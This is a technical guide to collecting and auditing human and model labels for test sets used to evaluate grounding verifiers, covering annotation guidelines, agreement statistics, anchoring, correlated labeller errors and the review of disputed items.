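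This rule magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 3% of supported sentences as unsupported. A response with ten supported sentences gets the right label only if all ten judgments are right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of that is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The chance of a wrong label is therefore 26%, and it rises to 46% for a response with 20 supported sentences. If the mistakes cluster in a few difficult responses, fewer responses will be mislabelled. Missing an unsupported sentence is less likely to change a response's label, because a response with three unsupported sentences keeps the right label unless the annotators miss all three.

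The rule also changes the share of items labelled unsupported. Annotators found unsupported text in 43.1% of RAGTruth's responses. In the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact's test set, where the unit is a claim, 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported, or about 8%. The samples differ, so these figures are not a sound basis for converting one rate into the other. A gap of this size is still unsurprising, because RAGTruth's responses average 131 words, perhaps six or seven sentences. If each sentence had an independent 8% chance of being unsupported, about 40% of responses would contain at least one unsupported sentence.

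A verifier's false alarms add up in the same way. With a 3% false alarm rate per sentence, a product that blocks a response whenever any sentence fails would block 26% of fully supported ten-sentence responses. Blocking only 5% of them would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per sentence, and so a lower threshold.

The team has to set the verifier's threshold for the unit the product acts on. If the product removes or highlights single sentences, the team should compare sentence scores with sentence labels. If one bad sentence blocks the whole response, the team should compare the lowest sentence score in each response with the response label. If the product acts on a single score for the whole response, the team should compare that score with the response label. A product that highlights sentences and also blocks responses may need two thresholds.

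### What to put in the annotation guideline

Chen and colleagues published TRIVIA+'s full guideline, which is a good starting point. A usable guideline contains:

1. A definition of support, with a test that annotators can apply. If the whole context could be true and the claim false, the claim is unsupported.
2. The material annotators may use. They should read the question, any earlier turns, the context and the full response. They may look up what a word means, but not whether a particular event happened.
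3. The unit, with instructions for working out pronouns and a label for sentences that remain unclear.
4. The labels, as a series of questions in a fixed order. Ding and colleagues' software rejected any label that didn't match the annotator's answers to the earlier questions.
5. A ruling on each hard case, with two examples from the product's own data, one that just passes and one that just fails.
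6. A rule for ties. TRIVIA+'s annotators choose "contradicted" over any other label that fits equally well, and "not mentioned" over "supported". A program should then work out the response label.
7. Faults to ignore. In TRIVIA+ these include clumsy writing, irrelevance and well-known falsehoods that the article itself contains. They also include wrong citation numbers, because users never see them. A product that displays citations needs a different rule.
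8. What to record besides the label, including the passage that settles the question, a short reason and the difficulty of the judgment. TRIVIA+'s highest difficulty rating is for text that several labels seem to fit.
9. A version number, which the software stores with every label. When the team changes a ruling on, say, rounding, it can then find the labels that annotators assigned under the old one.

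## Getting labels from people and from models

Even with a good guideline, annotators misread passages, get tired and disagree. The annotation process should limit their mistakes and record enough information to estimate how many remain.

### Choosing and training annotators

Judging support mostly takes careful reading. Niu and colleagues hired RAGTruth's annotators through a vendor at $25 an hour and required a degree in English, communications or a related field. For technical contexts, annotators also need to understand the subject. An annotator who doesn't know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug will mark a correct sentence as unsupported.

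Untrained online workers are cheaper, but their labels can be nearly useless. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether 400 texts were consistent with their sources. Three workers judged each text and had to explain their answers, and the researchers rejected clearly bad work. The workers still agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Those who had done more of the task did better but remained inconsistent. Some crowd workers also use language models to do their tasks, so labels bought as human may come from a model.

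Training helps annotators, but it doesn't make them reliable on long documents. Chen and colleagues trained TRIVIA+'s 18 annotators in two rounds, audited their work and gave feedback on recurring errors. Afterwards, an annotator working alone was right about 77% of the time.

Before the main work starts, all annotators should label the same pilot records and explain their labels, as in Rashkin and colleagues' study. If only 2% of responses contain errors, a random pilot of 50 to 100 records will include only one or two with errors, so it's worth adding planted errors and suspicious-looking responses. Somebody should relabel the pilot records under the final guideline before they go into the dataset.

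Marking the unsupported words also makes labels easier to check. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, had only sentence labels, which were hard to assess because the researchers couldn't tell which words the annotators had reacted to.

### What annotators should not see

The annotation screen should hide the verifier's score, the name of the model that wrote the response and everyone else's labels. An annotator who sees that the verifier gave a claim a score of 0.04 will look harder for a fault, and will label some debatable claims unsupported because the verifier flagged them. The verifier will then look more accurate than it is. A model's reputation can influence annotators in the same way, which would distort comparisons between models.

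The order of the records can also hint at their labels, for example if all the suspicious ones come first. Nahum and colleagues had two experts re-examine disputed examples in shuffled order, without showing them the original labels or the models' labels.

*ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for evaluating RAG systems, has sensible rules for its two annotators. Both received the same written instructions and judged only what was on the screen. They could not search the web or use AI tools, and they could not discuss their labels until both had finished. If annotators confer first, their agreement is a poor measure of how clear the task is.

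RAGTruth's annotators saw all six responses to a context on one page, which saves reading but lets one response affect how they label another. A detail the context never mentions may start to feel familiar if it appears in four of the six. A team that uses this layout should at least shuffle the responses differently for each annotator.

### How RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ collected labels

For RAGTruth, two annotators independently marked the unsupported text in each response, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably. With 17,790 responses, that makes 35,580 labels before any third reviews. If annotators are paid $25 an hour, each minute spent per label adds about $15,000 to the cost of a dataset this size.

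For the first third of TRIVIA+, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four votes matched, another two voted. Chen and colleagues then removed several weak annotators from the pool and collected three votes for each remaining item.

The first procedure pays for more labels only when the first two annotators disagree. But in the check after training, labels that two annotators agreed on were right 89% of the time. If that rate held in the main work, about one in nine of the sentences settled by the first two votes had the wrong label.

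### Majority votes

If three annotators are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.77³, or 46%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.77² × 0.23, or 41%. The majority is therefore right about 87% of the time, or about 92% with five annotators.

But people who read the same misleading passage tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 15% of claims fool every annotator, and each annotator is right on 77% of claims overall. A majority vote of three annotators is right on only 83% of claims, and adding more votes can't raise this above 85%.

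TRIVIA+'s figures are modest evidence that annotators make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If each were right 77% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would be right in 92% of agreements with two possible labels. With TRIVIA+'s four labels, the figure would be higher still, because two annotators who are both wrong agree only if they choose the same wrong label.

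Besides majority voting, Nahum and colleagues tried a strict rule, under which a single "inconsistent" vote decides the label. This makes sense if annotators mostly err by overlooking problems. Suppose each of three annotators independently misses 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Majority voting misses 22% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 3% of supported ones, while the strict rule misses 3% and wrongly flags 27%. If only 5% of claims are unsupported, more than four in five of the strict rule's "unsupported" labels are wrong. A lone "unsupported" vote is better used to send the claim to another reviewer.

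### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly, without needing to know any of the right answers. With two labels, it works like this:

1. Make a first guess at every claim's label, usually from the majority vote.
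2. Treat those guesses as correct. Calculate the share of claims that are unsupported, and for each annotator, the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they flagged.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is unsupported.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

As an example of step 3, suppose the current estimate is that 20% of claims are unsupported. Ana flags 90% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones. Ben and Carla each flag 50% of unsupported claims and 20% of supported ones. Now suppose Ana flags a claim that Ben and Carla both pass.

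- If the claim is unsupported, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5. Multiplying by the 20% of claims that are unsupported gives 0.045.
- If it is supported, the probability of the votes is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8. Multiplying by the other 80% gives 0.0256.

The probability that the claim is unsupported is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0256), or 64%, so Ana's label outweighs the other two. If Ben and Carla had flagged the claim and Ana had passed it, the probability would be 14%.

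With more than two labels, each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each true label. This can show, for instance, that someone regularly labels contradictions as "not mentioned". Chen and colleagues used the method to decide which annotators to remove and took the final labels from majority votes.

The method assumes that each annotator's error rates stay constant and, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. It also does not account for some items being harder than others, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. These are serious weaknesses for grounding labels. If Ben and Carla make the same mistakes, they will often agree, and the method can estimate low error rates for them and a high one for Ana.

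Estimating annotators' error rates from their votes alone also can't work if the same two annotators label everything. Their yes-or-no votes produce only three independent frequencies, but the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator make five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models in this way, and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. A grounding team that wants to combine two models' votes would also need human labels.

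### Why raw agreement misleads

RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement on responses is high for that dataset. The same percentage would be poor in a dataset with few errors, because two people who label nearly everything "supported" will agree most of the time even without reading the responses.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each annotator handed out the same proportions of labels at random:

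kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table below assumes that two annotators agree on 91.8% of 1,000 responses. It compares RAGTruth's prevalence of 43.1% with a prevalence of 5%, assuming in each case that both annotators flag responses at the prevalence rate.

| | 43.1% unsupported | 5% unsupported |
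|---|---|---|
| Both annotators flag | 390 | 9 |
| Only one flags | 82 | 82 |
| Neither flags | 528 | 909 |
| Observed agreement | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Chance agreement | 51.0% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.14 |

In the second dataset, each annotator flags 50 responses, but they agree on only 9. These labels can't provide a reliable detection rate, because the rate would depend almost entirely on which annotator's flags were used.

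The crowd workers in Nahum and colleagues' study agreed 60.5% of the time, but their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.07. The study's two experts had a kappa of 0.49 on 222 examples, most of them probably harder than average because the experts mainly reviewed cases where models had disputed the existing label. Their kappa rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences, which shows that they could settle most disputes, but only the initial 0.49 measures how reliably one expert labels alone. TRIVIA+'s kappa, measured on items with three independent votes, was 0.46.

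Two annotators who share a misconception can agree perfectly, so a high kappa doesn't show that their labels are correct. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which makes it hard to compare between datasets. A team should publish the counts alongside it.

### Where models save work

Nahum and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a label from a language model cost 100 to 1,000 times less than one from a person. At RAGTruth's rate of pay, a label that takes a person three minutes costs $1.25, so a model's would cost about a cent or less. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model took 96% less time than experts to evaluate clinical documents.

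The safest way to use these savings is to have a model label training data, where some mistakes are tolerable. *LEMON* (2026), a system that monitors language models for errors, used Qwen2.5-32B to add RAGTruth-style labels to responses from three newer models, marking the unsupported spans. The team inspected the labels and judged them accurate enough to train on. I would be more cautious about testing a verifier on them. Two of the three models were smaller members of the Qwen family, so the labeller may have shared some of their misreadings. The program also discarded any marked span that it couldn't find word for word in the response, which left that text labelled as correct.

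Models can also find evidence for annotators. A model quotes the passages that bear on a claim, a program checks that the quotes appear in the context, and the annotator decides whether they support the claim. In a context of 90,000 characters, this could save most of the reading. But quotes can't prove that a fact is missing from the context, and the model may overlook a sentence that contradicts the claim. TRIVIA+'s guideline warned annotators not to rely only on the quotes and highlights they were given, since these could leave out important information.

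Another option is triage, which uses models to choose the records people look at first. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend running several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. They found that people often disagreed on these texts too. For a verifier's test set, people also need to check some of the records on which the models agree, because the models can all be wrong.

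### How accurate a model's labels are

Chen and colleagues had a commercial model label TRIVIA+'s responses, and 74.9% of its labels matched the human ones. Labelling every response "supported" would have matched 65%. The labeller seems to have been the Claude judge from their detector tests, which used the same prompt and had the same accuracy. Going by that judge's published precision and recall, it labelled about 47% of responses "unsupported", while people labelled 35% that way, and four in ten of its "unsupported" labels were wrong.

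The model's score was close to the 77% for a single annotator, but the two figures measure different tasks. The annotators chose among four labels for each sentence, while the model gave one verdict on each response. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may also be cases where the human labels are wrong.

Combining several models helps less than combining several independent people would. Tamber and colleagues gave model judges human labels for other summaries of the same article, and Qwen 72B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o had balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%. A majority vote of the three would have reached roughly 86% if their mistakes had been independent, but it reached 80.7%. Adding o3-mini, the strongest of the four individually, did not improve the vote, which reached 80.2%.

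### The pull of a suggested label

A common compromise is to show annotators a model's label and let them correct it. This is faster, but it makes people more likely to agree with the model.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which NIST assessors judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of the 6,742 judgments they made from scratch and in 72% of the 4,165 they made after seeing GPT-4o's label.

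The two conditions used different topics, which may explain part of the 16-point difference. The pattern still looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. With suggestions, the assessors were much more likely to accept "partial support", the debatable middle label. But they rejected GPT-4o's most serious mistakes about as often in both conditions. Cases where GPT-4o chose "full support" and the assessors chose "no support" made up 5.9% of judgments made from scratch and 6.3% of those made with suggestions.

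*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also reports anchoring among crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and leaves open whether experts would resist it better. Debatable claims matter most for setting the threshold, since many of them score near it. If GPT-4o suggests the labels and the verifier is also built on GPT-4o, the same model will determine both the label and the score for many of those claims.

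*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for classifying speakers, sensibly had annotators make their own judgment before they saw the model's. An expert later reviewed the cases where the two differed, and in several of them the model had identified something that the annotators had missed. A grounding dataset built this way should keep both the first judgment and the final label, so that the team can measure how often the model's suggestion changed an annotator's mind.

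### Grading a verifier against a similar model

The risk is greater if no person checks the labels. Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors twice, once against people's labels and once against the commercial model's.

| Detector | Accuracy against people's labels | Accuracy against the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude judge with three worked examples | 73.8% | 93.0% |
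| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 72.7% | 68.5% |
| Claude judge with an optimized prompt | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The four detectors score within four points of each other against people's labels, but both Claude judges appear excellent against the model's labels. The judges' prompts were variations on the labeller's, so the 93% mostly measures how often a model agrees with itself after a small change in wording. A team that had only the model's labels would confidently pick a Claude judge and expect about a quarter as many mistakes as it would actually make.

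SelfCheckGPT also ran on Claude, but its accuracy didn't rise. It doesn't prompt the model for a verdict on the context, so its mistakes probably differ from the labeller's. Using a labeller from another company would reduce the problem, though models from different companies also share mistakes. Thakur and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 405B a sample of the sentences on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessors had disagreed. For sentences from the from-scratch condition, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. A negative kappa isn't surprising in a sample made up only of disagreements, where agreeing with one means disagreeing with the other, but Llama clearly agreed more with GPT-4o than with the assessors.

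### Whether people are still the better labellers

There is a strong case that human assessors are often wrong when they disagree with GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge the disputed sentences again. On sentences that the NIST assessors had labelled from scratch, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Some of the assessors' mistakes were oversights. One sentence described Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19, and the assessor chose "no support" even though the passage contained exactly that. Assessors also sometimes chose "full support" for sentences the passage didn't back, perhaps because they already knew the facts.

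GPT-4o made its own kinds of mistakes. It treated "police" and "security specialists" as the same, ignored details at the ends of sentences, and gave partial credit to passages that only shared a sentence's theme. The study also had only one independent judge. But it does show that when a model disagrees with a trained assessor, the model isn't necessarily wrong.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who gave 14 text-classification tasks from published political science research, with 100 texts each, to 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and clearly more often than the crowd workers did. Rewriting an unclear set of instructions raised agreement among the students and between students and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude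 that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders.

I think this shows that hurried or untrained annotators are no longer worth paying for this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about trained annotators. The three students who did the annotation also wrote the paper, and to keep the comparison fair they didn't discuss hard cases, as a real annotation team would during training. They also wrote the instructions as a prompt, with help from GPT-5.5. And deciding whether a speech is about a given topic is a different task from finding one wrong number in a long document.

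Other evidence from 2026 is less favourable to models. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and in which people agreed on error spans more with each other than with models. It also describes a statistical test for whether a model can replace an annotator, but warns that the test is unreliable when human annotators don't agree much. The test may well be unreliable for TRIVIA+, which has a kappa of 0.46. In Do Rosario and Atef's test this autumn, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy against human grounding labels was only 73.8%, although an unknown share of its errors must be faults in the labels.

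A model's labels can also be accurate enough to rank systems but too inaccurate to set a verifier's threshold. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found that GPT-OSS 120B ranked whole systems by support in much the same order as NIST's assessors, but its scores for individual questions differed much more from theirs. Averaging over many questions cancels out some of the mistakes in a ranking, but they don't cancel in the same way for a threshold, because it depends on which particular claims are unsupported.

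I would still use trained people to label a test set, with models finding evidence and catching oversights after the first judgment. A team that can't do this should at least check its model against people on its own data, and decide beforehand what result would be good enough. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) did this for a model that scored whether cited passages supported claims. The model would qualify only if it agreed with two outside annotators on at least 70% of claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40.

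The annotators agreed with each other on 94 of 100 claims, a kappa of 0.81. The model agreed with the annotators on only 17 of the 50 claims from the RAG system, because a software setting that cut off long passages had affected 49 of the 50. In 14 cases, the model marked a claim as unsupported when both annotators could see the support. In 13 of those, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after character 1,500, in text that the model never received.

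## Finding wrong and disputed labels

Some labels will be wrong however carefully a team collects them, and some claims have no clearly right label under the guideline. Relabelling everything would cost about as much as the first round of labelling, so teams usually run several models over the finished dataset and have people recheck any label that differs from a model's output. This finds many mistakes, but it misses an important kind, the wrong labels that every model also gives, and it can bias the dataset towards those models.

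### Checking 1,749 labels against four models

For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 public benchmarks, eleven of them from LLM-AggreFact. About half had the label "supported". The search for bad labels had three steps:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the human label in 40% of the examples.
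2. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, made three checks on the dissenting explanations. It checked whether the explanation covered every important part of the claim, whether the reasoning matched the verdict, and whether each step was sound. In 344 examples, an explanation passed all three.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344, which took about four minutes per example. They answered two questions: is the model's reasoning correct, and is anything about it debatable?

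If both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted the example as a model error. They classed the rest as ambiguous. They found 117 wrong labels, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous examples, so they clearly upheld the original label in only about one case in five. The readers initially agreed on just 52.4% of the examples, and reviewed 171 of them again to separate real ambiguity from their own mistakes.

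| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete, for example giving only part of a name that the claim gives in full |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact from elsewhere, such as that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on how exact a number has to be |
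| Other | 2.5% | |

An example can belong to more than one kind. One news summary is supported only if the reader knows that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club, which the reader has to infer because the article doesn't state it.

The researchers put the 159 ambiguous examples in a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, in ClearFacts. Most of the labels they corrected or removed were "unsupported". The number of unsupported examples fell from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported ones rose slightly. In AggreFact-CNN, only 21 of the 47 unsupported examples were left. Reader A, the commercial model that caught 37% of the "unsupported" summaries in that dataset, may therefore have been right about some of the summaries it passed. But the 47 weren't a random sample, because the researchers had already filtered out unclear statements and balanced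 the labels. They warn against applying their overall figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks.

Cleaning the labels raised every verifier's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) by 8 to 13 points. It also changed the ranking, moving MiniCheck 7B from second to fifth out of nine and OpenAI's o1 from third to second.

The checking method may explain part of MiniCheck's fall. If o1 disagreed with a wrong label, there was a good chance that o3-mini or GPT-4o, from the same company, did too, which would have sent the label for review. If only MiniCheck disagreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed it. Seo and colleagues left the four checking models out of the ranking but kept closely related ones.

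The same selection helps explain the results on GrayFacts, where o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 against the original labels and MiniCheck 30.9, both lower than random guessing would usually score. These examples are in GrayFacts because a large model had disagreed with their labels, so other large models were bound to disagree with many of them too.

Nahum and colleagues used a similar method on 640 examples from four datasets and found that 6% to 21% of the labels in each dataset were wrong. In one mislabelled example, the passage calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the claim "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent with it. The published percentages imply that the models' answers differed from 182 labels, 84 of which were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they differed from were wrong, so a team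 with little time should start with the most confident disagreements.

### Why wrong labels can raise or lower a score

Wrong labels don't always lower a verifier's score. Chen and colleagues scored the same verifier, a Claude judge with three worked examples in its prompt, against five versions of TRIVIA+'s test labels.

| Test labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean human labels | 0.692 | 73.8% |
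| Labels from a language model | 0.929 | 93.0% |
| 15% replaced with labels from individual annotators who disagreed with the final label | 0.682 | 71.6% |
| 15% replaced with dissenting labels picked at random | 0.636 | 68.4% |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.613 | 65.6% |

Random label flips make the judge look less accurate than it is. Most of its verdicts are right, so a flipped label is more likely to turn a right verdict into an apparent mistake than the reverse. The clean results imply that about 35% of the responses are unsupported, and that the judge flags 85% of these and 32% of the supported ones. If 15% of the labels are flipped in a set of 1,000 responses, 350 of them unsupported, the group labelled "unsupported" will contain about 297 responses that belong there and 98 that don't. The judge flags 85% of the 297 but only 32% of the 98, so its measured detection rate falls to 72%.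 Its measured false alarm rate rises to 37% because some unsupported responses are now labelled "supported".

Medical researchers know about this effect. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that when experts' readings are unreliable, studies underestimate how well a test identifies both sick and healthy patients.

Labels from a language model have the opposite effect because the labeller and the judge make mistakes on the same responses, and these shared mistakes count as correct verdicts. The labels were wrong on about 25% of responses and the judge on about 26%. If these mistakes were unrelated, the judge would have matched the labels 62% of the time. It matched them 93% of the time, which implies that both were wrong on about 22% of responses.

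The earlier results for the Claude judges and the other detectors showed that this is especially misleading when a team compares verifiers. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's errors and the other's didn't.

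Human labelling mistakes lowered the judge's score less than random label flips did. Chen and colleagues suggest that people mislabel hard responses, on which the judge also makes mistakes, so some of the errors cancel out.

Label noise also moves a detector's threshold when the threshold is tuned on the noisy labels. Chen and colleagues chose SelfCheckGPT's threshold by maximizing F1 on the test labels. With Claude as the underlying model, the published figures imply that the detector flagged about 40% of responses when the labels were clean and 69% when 15% of them were flipped at random. Flipping labels can't by itself change how many responses a detector flags, so the threshold must have moved. The flips left mislabelled responses at every score, so flagging most responses gave the best F1.

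Noise can push the threshold the other way under another rule. Suppose a team accepts false alarms on 5% of supported claims, but 3% of the claims labelled "supported" are errors the annotators overlooked and the verifier catches. These correct flags are counted as false alarms, which leaves only two percentage points for real ones. The team then sets the threshold too low, and the verifier misses errors it could have caught.

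When a model similar to the verifier labels the data, the verifier's results look better than they should. If both models accept claims that depend on outside knowledge, those claims get "supported" labels and high scores. The two classes then look neatly separated, and the team picks a threshold that passes all of these claims. The reported detection rate doesn't count them as misses.

### Specialists as auditors

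*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are better at judging a model's objections than at labelling alone. The specialists were doctoral students, who checked whether claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects were true according to the wider scientific literature. This is harder than judging whether a given context supports a claim, because the annotator has to find the evidence, and a single claim can take hours. The accuracy figures therefore shouldn't be read as estimates of how accurate grounding annotators are.

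The test set had 621 claims, including 143 hidden ones with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. In three further rounds, each with a stronger AI agent, they saw the agent's verdicts and evidence and decided whether to change their labels. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The researchers call this procedure "audit-then-score", because an agent receives its score only after the auditors have ruled on its objections.

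This is a large improvement, but 84% of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have got 84% right. The result mainly shows that the specialists became better at spotting planted errors. It is weak evidence about whether they also became too suspicious, because only 23 of the claims were supported. The researchers also didn't measure how much the specialists would have improved by taking a second look without an agent's help.

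The results of the first audit, worked out from the published percentages, show where the improvement came from.

| Specialist's first label | Agent's verdict | Hidden claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists judged the agent's objections well. They accepted 32 of its 40 valid corrections and wrongly deferred to it on only 4 of the 23 claims where they had been right and it was wrong. The audit did not correct any labels that both the specialists and the agent had wrong.

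Auditing also took fairly little time. The first round of labelling took 65.5% of the specialists' time on the test set, and the three audits took 21%, 8% and 6%. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the specialists had audited only a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round, the final accuracy was still 89.5%.

### Errors that no model disputes

Those 16 claims illustrate the main weakness of checking only disagreements, which is that nobody examines an example when the label and the models are wrong in the same way. In Seo and colleagues' study, people never examined 1,405 of the 1,749 examples. In about 350 of these, a model disagreed with the label but its explanation failed one of the checks. Some of those labels could still be wrong, because a model can reach the right verdict by bad reasoning. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain, but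 their preliminary experiments suggested there were few. Nahum and colleagues also kept the original label without checking it whenever their models agreed with it.

The missed label errors are probably mostly wrong "supported" labels. Models that are too lenient will flag "unsupported" labels and miss wrong "supported" ones, which would fit the direction of most of the changes in ClearFacts. Wrong "supported" labels distort a verifier's measured detection rate most when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are labelled "unsupported" and a verifier catches 45 of them, a detection rate of 90%. If 2% of the other 950 claims are also unsupported and the verifier passes all 19, its true detection rate is 45 out of 69, or 65%.

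Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepancy analysis. Only patients whose new test disagrees with an imperfect reference test get a further test to decide which result is right. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also lists "discrepant testing" as a source of bias.

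The bias favours the model used for checking. If reviewers look only at claims where one model's verdict differs from the label, every label they change turns one of that model's apparent mistakes into a correct verdict. They never examine the verdicts that already match the label, so the model's score can rise but not fall, even if many of those verdicts are wrong. The same applies to an agent in DeepFact when it is scored against labels that its own objections have just changed.

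Nahum and colleagues' ranking may show this effect. GPT-4, one of the models whose combined verdicts determined which labels to review, rose from third to first after the corrections. DeBERTa, a small model trained on examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. Some of this change is probably real, since DeBERTa may have learned the original annotators' mistakes, but the review was much more likely to help GPT-4 than DeBERTa.

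A team can estimate how many wrong labels the models agree with by auditing a random sample of the labels they agree with. If the models agree with 800 of 1,000 labels, people might relabel 100 of the 800 and find three mistakes. The best estimate is then 24 wrong labels among the 800, but because the sample is small, the real number could plausibly be from about 5 to 68. Sampling "supported" and "unsupported" labels separately lets the team estimate how many unsupported claims the annotators labelled "supported". If there are too many, the team has to relabel the rest.

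Reviewers should receive the agreed and disputed claims in one shuffled list, without the original label or the models' verdicts. Seo and colleagues instead showed their readers a model's argument against the label and no argument for it. The model's argument had already passed three checks. This probably made the readers more likely to side with the model. A team can show reviewers the arguments after their first judgment, ideally one for each label. If the team is comparing several verifiers, it should review every claim where any of them disagrees with the original label, so that each verifier has the same chance to benefit from corrections.

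Reviewers also have to judge claims only against the supplied context. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and paper abstracts, includes the claim that ADHD drugs don't increase the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supports the claim, but Huang and colleagues' verifier rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Changing the label in a grounding dataset would introduce an error, even though the newer studies may be a good reason to doubt the claim. Another SciFact label does need correcting. The claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer is labelled as supported, but the abstract reports no convincing link only for common variants of the gene.

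### Correcting, removing or keeping disputed items

If a label clearly breaks the guideline, the team should correct it. Ambiguous claims are harder because there may be no right label.

Removing ambiguous claims from a dataset, as in ClearFacts, makes it easier to compare verifiers on claims that have definite answers. But users' claims will include ambiguous ones, and verifiers disagree most about these. The verdicts of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched on 85% of ClearFacts but only 69% of GrayFacts, which contains the ambiguous claims.

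Removing debatable claims can also hide the ones that matter most for choosing a threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 scored claims, 60 debatable ones scored about 0.6, between the clear errors and the clearly supported claims. Without those 60, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 both look perfect. In use, a threshold of 0.3 would pass all the debatable claims, while 0.7 would flag them all.

It's usually better to keep disputed claims in a test set under a separate label. Ding and colleagues do this with their "ambiguous" label. In one of their examples, a summary states that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Both labels are on record, so anyone who disagrees can see what the dispute is about.

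Ding and colleagues point out that Seo and colleagues' automatic search can't distinguish an ambiguous claim from a wrong label. For their own dataset, Ding and colleagues first had annotators identify the ambiguous sentences and those that depend on outside knowledge. They then ran five models on the remaining sentences, and the annotators reviewed every label that differed from at least one model's output.

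A separate label for disputed claims lets a team report how a verifier treats them and calculate its error rates both ways. Here is an invented example.

| | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsupported | 85 | 100 |
| Disputed | 20 | 40 |
| Clearly supported | 43 | 860 |

If the disputed claims count as supported, the detection rate is 85% and the false alarm rate is 7%. If they count as unsupported, the rates are 75% and 5%. If the threshold is acceptable either way, the team doesn't need to settle the dispute. Otherwise, it has to decide how the product should treat these claims.

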